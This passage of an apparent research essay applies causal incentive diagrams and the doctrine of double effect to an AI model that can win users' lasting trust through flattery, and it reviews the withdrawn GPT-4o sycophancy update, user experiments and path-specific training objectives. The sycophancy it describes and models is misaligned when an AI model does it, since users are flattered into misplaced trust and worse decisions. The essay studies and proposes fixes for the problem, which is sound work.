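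The translation is not exact. Someone could evacuate an area before a pilot destroys it, so "the area is destroyed" and "the civilians are dead" can be set separately, and the rule treats them as separate variables. FitzPatrick, however, holds that destroying the area constitutes destroying the people in it. That relation depends on the civilians being there, whereas a modeller has to choose variables that make sense in every circumstance the model covers.

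The phrase "in principle" in the definition of separately settable leaves a similar choice about which ways of setting a variable count. If miracles count, a man can be in pieces and alive, and the potholers may have their two nodes. If only the methods available to a particular developer count, he would have to merge reliance with lasting trust whenever he couldn't change one alone. The rule works for the assistant because an ordinary review is enough to separate reliance from lasting trust.

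Software adds cases in which a rule, rather than nature, ties two states together. Suppose that when a user accepts one answer, the program accepts all later ones. Accepting that answer then constitutes a standing permission, much as an F constitutes ineligibility for financial aid in FitzPatrick's example. A modeller would still treat acceptance and permission as separate variables, because the developer can change the setting, and the question of who is answerable for the permission then concerns the developer rather than the assistant.

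#### Asking whether the user was useful

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, counts it against an agent if she intends to affect someone in a way that will cause harm, even if she does not intend the harm. To turn this into a rule for diagrams, we add a node for harm and look for any state of the user that passes the incentive test and has a path to that node. Suppose lasting trust leads some users to follow the assistant next month when its advice is wrong. In drawing 1, reliance is useful to the assistant and leads through lasting trust to the harm. In drawing 2, the merged node "trust" is useful and leads to the harm. In drawing 3, reliance has its own node, and the rule gives the same verdict as in the other two. Quinn hoped to achieve this consistency by not asking whether the agent intends the harm itself.

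The rule fails on Drawing 4, which leaves out reliance. There, lasting trust leads to the harm but is useless to the assistant, and task success is useful but has no arrow to the harm. Merging variables can also make the rule give the wrong answer. If a long explanation strained the user's eyes, a modeller might combine eyestrain and reliance into one node, "the user's condition". That node would be useful to the assistant and lead to sore eyes, although the strain itself did nothing for the assistant.

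The rule's larger fault is that it covers too many cases. Fischer and colleagues consider a defence of Quinn on which the terror bomber's agency is direct because her further means is to drop a bomb on a city, and the harm comes from that. They answer that the same reasoning would also make Jack's agency direct, since his further means was to get Sam to drive to the coffeehouse. The honest assistant is in Jack's position. It is useful to the assistant that someone acts on its answer, and this leads to harm, but the harm itself is of no use to it.

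Ordinary teaching has the same structure. A teacher explains a method so that her pupils will use it and pass an examination. They do, but a few of them also rely on her judgement for years afterwards, which harms them. The pupils' use of the method serves her purpose and leads to the harm, so the rule as stated counts the case as direct agency.

Quinn's limit to violations of moral rights avoids this result. Fischer and his co-authors note that without this limit, a commander who sends troops into battle in a justified war would count as a direct agent of their deaths. They also argue that Quinn must require the involvement to be at least somewhat bad for the person, since otherwise his definition would include people who intended something good for the victim. A lesson that the pupils want violates no right and isn't bad for them, and the same is true of an honest explanation. Flattery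 in place of a useful caveat might violate the user's right not to be deceived, as Jack's story about the music violated Sam's.

The limit gives sensible moral verdicts but no longer identifies what the assistant sought. Suppose the developer adds the later reward for lasting trust. The assistant may still give an honest explanation that the user has no complaint about. Quinn's rule would then clear an assistant that had an incentive to gain the user's trust and gained it.

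### Where the likeness ends

Choosing variables is similar to the closeness problem, but not the same. In both, the verdict about something depends on how it is described, and the theory used to reach the verdict has no rule for choosing the description. The problems differ because the descriptions in a bomber's plan and in a diagram come from different sources, and because the doctrine is used to answer a different question about them.

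#### Where the descriptions come from

A human plan includes its own descriptions of the options. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein model what a person is deciding as a set of mutually exclusive options. She can intend something only if it matches one of these options or several of them taken together. In their example, Carol is deciding whether to buy alcohol and whether to drink it. None of her four options specifies whether she has a hangover. She therefore intends to buy and drink alcohol but doesn't intend to have a hangover, though she is sure that she will have one.

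Even here, the description can change the verdict. A more reflective drinker also thinks about the hangover, so her options include "buy, drink and have a hangover". On a simple reading, the theory would imply that she intends the hangover. Beddor and Goldstein suggest excluding anything the person believes does not causally help to satisfy her desires, and they rely on a common-sense list of the actions she is considering. A theorist therefore still has to edit the first list of descriptions that her deliberation supplies.

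Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, holds that our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, which lies outside the agent's mind, determines what the agent intends. That may be enough to show that the potholers intend to kill the man, since people ordinarily understand blowing a man up as killing him. It helps less with the assistant, because in ordinary speech "winning her trust" covers both reliance and lasting trust.

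The modeller chooses the variables in a diagram of the assistant. *The Reasons that Agents Act* allows a model to represent either the agent's view of the world or the world itself, and recommends the second for inferring intentions from behaviour. If the model represents the world itself, there may be no deliberation from which to take a list of variables. Developers do have one advantage over anyone who studies a bomber, because causal relationships often follow directly from how people design an agent and its objective, as *Agent Incentives* points out. A developer who knows the reward formula can say whether lasting trust adds to the reward, but can't tell from the formula whether to draw trust as one node or two.

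#### What the verdict is for

The doctrine of double effect is used to judge whether an act is permissible. An incentive verdict describes what an optimal policy gains, which doesn't directly imply anything about permissibility. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient causes harm as a means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such cases to warn against reading the doctrine as a ban on intending any harm. It also cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must still accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

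Walzer's requirement shows that calling the assistant's influence "incidental" does little to excuse it. Suppose a reworded explanation would cut the probability of lasting trust from 0.64 to 0.34 and lower the probability of task success only from 0.72 to 0.719. The original assistant would keep its first wording even if lasting trust were doing the user great damage, because its utility gives no weight to that damage. Bennett once suggested that the tactical bomber treats his victims as nothing, which is in a way worse than treating them as means. FitzPatrick replies that such a bomber may take their lives very seriously and act only after weighing them against his objective, but this defence is not available for an agent whose utility omits the harm.

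Lasting trust, unlike death in the bombing cases, is also not in itself a harm. If the assistant's later advice is better than the user's own judgement, she benefits from being ready to follow it. So even if the assistant did seek her trust, that could be welcome, and the doctrine would apply only once someone had shown that the trust was misplaced or that she was losing an ability she wanted to keep.

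#### Things that can come apart

In the bombing and cave cases, splitting the event seems evasive. The potholers divide one terrible event into a part they wanted and a part they did not, and defenders of closeness try to treat the two parts as one again. With the original assistant, merging is misleading because it presents lasting trust as something the assistant needed. Either operation can correct one description and distort another, depending on how the things described are connected.

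Reliance causes lasting trust, but a user can have either without the other, so a developer can test the claim that the assistant did not need the trust. The potholers' claim that they did not need the fat man's death can't be tested this way, because he can't be both in pieces and alive.

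## When should trust and task success be modelled as separate variables?

A developer can look for users who succeed at a task without coming to trust the assistant, and for users who trust it without succeeding. Even if some exist, a modeller might have reasons to represent trust and success as a single node in a diagram. Four criteria could guide the choice, and each has a drawback.

### Can the system move one without the other?

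Reliance and lasting trust can be set separately because somebody, such as a reviewer, could change lasting trust alone. A stricter criterion is whether the assistant itself can change one variable without the other. If every option that raises lasting trust also raises task success in proportion, the assistant never has to choose between them, so merging them into one node hides no such choice.

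In the original choice between an explained and a bare answer, the two always move together. Explaining raises success by 0.40 and lasting trust by 0.30, and explaining to only some users raises both in the same ratio. Flattery breaks the link. It gives a success rate of 0.702 and lasting trust of 0.82. An assistant could reach the same success rate without flattery by giving plain reasons 95.5 per cent of the time and bare answers otherwise, since

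0.955 × 0.72 + 0.045 × 0.32 = 0.702.

Lasting trust would then be only about 0.63. The two policies help users equally often, but one produces far more trust, so by this criterion the modeller has to separate trust from task success once flattery is available.

A developer can check the criterion by testing what the assistant is able to do, without any theory of what it wants. But the verdict on an honest explanation then depends on options the assistant turned down, even if it gives the same explanation for the same reason. If flattery was not an option, a modeller may use drawing 3 and report that lasting trust was part of something the assistant sought. If the assistant could have flattered the user, she must split the node and report that lasting trust was incidental.

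A language model can also choose from so many sentences that at least one will separate almost any two states of a user, such as being convinced and being reassured, so the criterion implies a separate node for every state the modeller can name. She could ignore separations below a certain size, but she would have to choose that threshold.

### Does its behaviour respond to the difference?

Another approach is to change the assistant's circumstances and see whether its choices change. Suppose everyone who acted on a flattering answer developed lasting trust. The original assistant would still give plain reasons, because they succeed more often. Suppose instead that the flattering answer kept its useful caveat and succeeded slightly more often than the plain one, for 0.729 of users instead of 0.702. The assistant would switch to flattery. It responds to a change in success but not to a change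 in lasting trust, and a single node for both can't represent that difference. The method comes from the behavioural test of intention, but here it is used to choose the variables.

Like the procedure in *Discovering Agents*, this method can confirm a split the experimenter has already thought of, but it won't reveal a new one. It can also miss a weak incentive. If the developer rewards lasting trust with a weight of 0.05, the assistant makes the same choices in both trials as it would without that reward. Even when flattery wins over everyone who acts on the answer, the extra trust is worth 0.27 × 0.05 ≈ 0.014, which is less than the 0.018 lost in task success.

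This is also somewhat circular, because a modeller who knows that the assistant's choices respond to lasting trust already knows much of what she wanted to learn from the diagram. She can still use the diagram to predict what would happen if, for example, the developer removed the reward.

### Does one part bear on power or harm?

Someone who worries about an assistant's growing influence has a simpler reason to give lasting trust its own node. Lasting trust carries the assistant's influence into later decisions, and the definitions apply only to nodes. *Discovering Agents* similarly recommends that modellers include the variables they care about.

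Adding a node for the worrying variable isn't enough. Drawing 4 had a node for lasting trust but was still faulty because it left out reliance, so the modeller has to include common causes too. She may also have to split lasting trust into several variables, since a user who will follow the assistant's advice on spreadsheets has given it much less influence than one who will follow its advice on how to vote.

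The diagram now reflects the modeller's concerns, so a developer and a regulator could draw the same assistant differently. This matters little as long as each states the question they are asking, because the facts then determine the answer. A more serious problem is that the diagram will leave out any harm that nobody has thought of. Deciding whether lasting trust counts as a harm is also partly a moral question about how much people should decide for themselves.

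### Does the verdict survive in several diagrams?

A cautious modeller might draw every diagram she considers defensible and report only the verdicts that hold in all of them.

If we apply the rule strictly to drawings 1, 2 and 3, almost no verdicts remain. Reliance has no node in drawing 2, success has none in drawing 3, and lasting trust has one only in drawing 1. The only verdict common to all three is that the assistant seeks its own utility, which was never in doubt. The drawings differ less in their predictions, since all three imply that the original assistant will choose not to flatter.

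A looser rule would count a positive verdict on a merged node as a positive verdict on each of its parts. Under this rule, the original assistant gets a negative verdict on lasting trust from drawing 1 and a positive one from the other two, so the modeller reports a disagreement. If the developer adds the later reward of 0.5 for lasting trust, all three drawings give a positive verdict. The looser rule therefore distinguishes the two assistants, which drawing 2 alone could not do, but only because the set includes drawing 1. A developer who left out drawing 1 would report, as a robust finding, that both assistants sought lasting trust.

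So somebody still has to use the other criteria to decide which diagrams are defensible. When defensible diagrams give different answers, the difference is worth reporting. A reader learns more from "The influence is sought if we count acting on the answer as part of trust, but incidental if we count only readiness to follow later advice" than from either half alone.

Under three of the criteria, trust and task success should be modelled as separate variables if an assistant can win trust by means that don't help the user. This is true by stipulation in the running example, but whether it is true of real systems is an empirical question.

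### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of independent judgement *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The update described in the paper added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened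 the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

This resembles the assistant whose utility is S + wL, which starts to flatter once w passes 0.1. In both cases the developer combines something users may feel with something that helps them, and the relative weights decide which one prevails. The likeness is only rough, because a thumbs-up records how a user felt about one response, while L records whether she will follow the assistant in future.

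OpenAI's review before the launch shows how a merged measure of user approval can conceal sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals did not distinguish approval of good advice from approval of flattery. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, which amounts to treating sycophancy as a separate variable.

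A few days earlier, in a shorter statement called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But suppose users who trust the assistant also report more satisfaction months later, whatever the quality of its advice. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would then add a path from lasting trust to reward, giving the assistant an incentive to influence lasting trust that short-term ratings might not have created. Whether this happens depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, which the statement doesn't specify.

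Neither account includes figures for users' trust or the model's accuracy. The episode makes it plausible that approval diverged from the quality of advice in a deployed model, but measurements have to come from experiments.

### Experiments on trust and accuracy

The experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to measuring both trust and task success. It compared GPT-5.4-mini under three sets of instructions with a baseline that had no such instructions. The "objective" set told the model to put accuracy before agreement. The "soft-sycophantic" set told it to be supportive but allowed it to raise concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" set told it to agree with users even against the facts.

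Naveed and Fain first tested how well each version kept to correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a different answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent, the soft version 44.7 per cent and the hard version 8.7 per cent. On a test of general knowledge without pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55 per cent, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to people without changing its general knowledge.

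They then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions and had them discuss three policy questions with it. On a five-point scale, participants trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the baseline after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. Ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

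Taken at face value, the results show two cases where trust and accuracy did not move together. From the baseline to the objective version, accuracy rose while trust fell. From the baseline to the hard version, accuracy fell sharply while trust stayed about the same. The second comparison is weaker, because with about fifty people per version the study could easily have missed a difference in trust of a fifth of a point. Both comparisons also combine results from different tasks. The accuracy results come from TruthfulQA, while the trust results come from discussions of policy questions that have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that anyone trusted the model more *because* it was wrong.

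In a separate study, 198 people wrote two short emails each and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Another model measured success by grading the emails from 0 to 5, without being told which version had given the feedback. Average scores rose by between 0.24 and 0.34 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions, even though the differences between them had mattered so much on TruthfulQA.

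#### Trust after agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely people thought they were to use a model again for similar questions, which is closer to lasting trust. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that sided with either them or the community. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

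In both experiments, participants who had the sycophantic model rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to it. They trusted its competence more, by 6 per cent in the imagined quarrels and 8 per cent in the live conversations, and its moral character more, by 6 and 9 per cent respectively. But they were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 and 10 per cent. Participants called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other model, which suggests that they did not notice the sycophancy.

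Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three preregistered experiments and 2,405 participants in all.

The imagined quarrels are better evidence that trust and task success can be separated, because the community's verdict provides a standard and participants placed more trust in the response that departed from it. The real conflicts had no such standard. The comparison was also extreme, since the researchers had instructed the other model to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may reflect annoyance at being condemned rather than pleasure at being flattered. In both experiments, the researchers asked about future use straight after a single encounter. They didn't observe whether people came back, or whether those who did followed the advice.

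Flattery doesn't always raise trust, either. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that separately varied two components of sycophancy: whether the model adapted its opinions to the user's and whether its tone was complimentary. Agreement seemed authentic and increased trust when the tone was neutral, but seemed less authentic and reduced trust when the tone was complimentary. So the running example's assumption that flattery raises lasting trust from 0.7 to 0.9 among those who act on the answer may not hold for every kind of flattery. A diagram with one node for "sycophancy" would average over two components whose effects depend on each other, which is much the same problem as with total cholesterol.

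The recommender experiment described earlier seems to conflict with this, since people's trust followed the recommender's accuracy. This may be because participants could judge every song for themselves. Someone who argues about single-use plastics or a family quarrel gets no such feedback. If so, trust and success diverge mostly where users can't check the answer, and merging the two into one node will do less harm when modelling an assistant that writes code with automatic tests than one that gives personal advice. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. Naveed and Fain recommend studies that examine accuracy, agreement and conversational style within the same interaction, which would help to test it.

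#### Training a model to be warm

Instructions affect a model only while they are in force, whereas training changes the model itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and language models, had the model's replies rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content, and trained five models on the result. Before and after training, they asked each model 500 questions from each of three tests, covering medicine, general facts and common falsehoods, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories.

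The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.43 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To check whether training in general caused the increase, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower.

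A developer can evidently make a model's style much colder without making it less accurate, but training for warmth made all five models less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and they checked with human raters that the trained models seemed warmer. They did not measure whether anyone trusted the warm models more or acted on their answers, so the study bears only on the link between style and task success.

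#### Agreeable models with different incentives

These results support giving trust and success separate nodes, but they provide very little evidence about whether any of the models sought trust. Naveed and Fain, like Cheng and colleagues, told their models to be agreeable, and a model may gain trust only as a result of following that instruction.

The warm models are an even clearer case. Ibrahim and colleagues trained them to imitate rewritten text, and users' reactions to the new replies did not affect the training. That stage of training therefore had no path from a user's trust to the training objective. The GPT-4o update used people's ratings as a reward, so its training could contain such a path. A user might find the two models equally ingratiating. The causal analysis distinguishes them only because it includes how each was trained, which no amount of data on trust and accuracy would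 reveal.

### Cutting the path from trust to reward

The choice of variables also determines what a developer can fix. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose a way to train an agent that gains nothing by influencing certain parts of its environment. They call a part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

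Lasting trust fits the description of a delicate variable well, because the right amount depends on how reliable the assistant is on the matter at hand. Rewarding more trust would encourage flattery, while rewarding less would punish good answers. The method removes the path from the delicate variable to the agent's training reward, which avoids having to specify the correct reward for trust.

Take the assistant with the later reward, whose utility is S + 0.5L and which therefore prefers to flatter. The method works as follows.

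1. Choose a default action, here the bare answer, and estimate the lasting trust each user would have had after it. On average this is 0.34.
2. For each action the assistant might take, let task success follow from that action as usual, but hold lasting trust at its value under the default.
3. Train the assistant to maximise the utility calculated in this way.

The explained answer now scores 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.89. Flattery scores 0.702 + 0.17 = 0.872, because the extra trust it produces no longer counts, so the assistant gives plain reasons instead.

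A developer whose diagram has only the merged node from drawing 3, "a satisfied, loyal user", can't do this. She can only hold the whole node at its default value or leave it alone. The table shows what the assistant would maximise in each case.

| Option | Nothing held fixed | Lasting trust held fixed | "Satisfied, loyal user" held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explained answer | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
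| Explained answer with flattery | 1.112 | 0.872 | 0.49 |
| Best option | Flattery | Plain reasons | All equal |

Holding the merged node fixed removes the incentive to flatter, but it also removes every incentive to help. The merged node in drawing 2 has a similar defect because it contains reliance. If that node is fixed, only 40 of every 100 users act on the answer whatever the assistant does, so the assistant has no reason to explain anything. The developer could fix only the part of a merged node that records lasting trust, but doing so splits the node into separate variables.

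A thumbs-up raises the same difficulty in practice, because a single rating may reflect a correct answer, a pleasant tone or trust built up over months. To apply the method, a developer would have to estimate the rating each user would have given if her trust had stayed at its default level. For some tasks it would be easier to measure success directly and reward only that, for instance by checking whether a spreadsheet gives the right total.

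#### What the method leaves in place

The assistant in the table has no incentive to influence lasting trust, but its explanations still raise that trust. Farquhar and his co-authors stress that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. If honest explanations alone lead people to rely on an assistant too much, cutting the path from trust to reward won't prevent that overreliance.

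The method also allows an agent to exploit changes that it had no incentive to cause. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent could push into a river. If training treats the person as always on the path, pushing them gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short one. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to cultivate lasting trust, but it might still take advantage of trust users had already given it.

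The default is also hard to estimate. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the quantity the method requires, so a developer has to simulate users or make further assumptions about them. In the running example, the choice of default doesn't affect the result, because lasting trust adds the same amount to every option. The choice would matter if trust also changed how useful an answer was.

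The paper tests the method on simulated users of a content recommender. Users who get good recommendations become more active, which the researchers call loyalty, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated preferences as delicate, and their method slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, although even random recommendations caused some drift.

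The researchers assumed that building loyalty through good service is acceptable, so they did not treat loyalty as delicate. As a result, their method left the change in loyalty about as large as before. Loyalty in their simulation is the closest match to lasting trust in the running example. A developer who divided the variables the same way would therefore protect users' tastes but leave the assistant free to pursue users' trust. That does no harm to trust in the simulation, where users become more loyal only by clicking on what the recommender shows them, but an assistant could also gain trust by flattering users.
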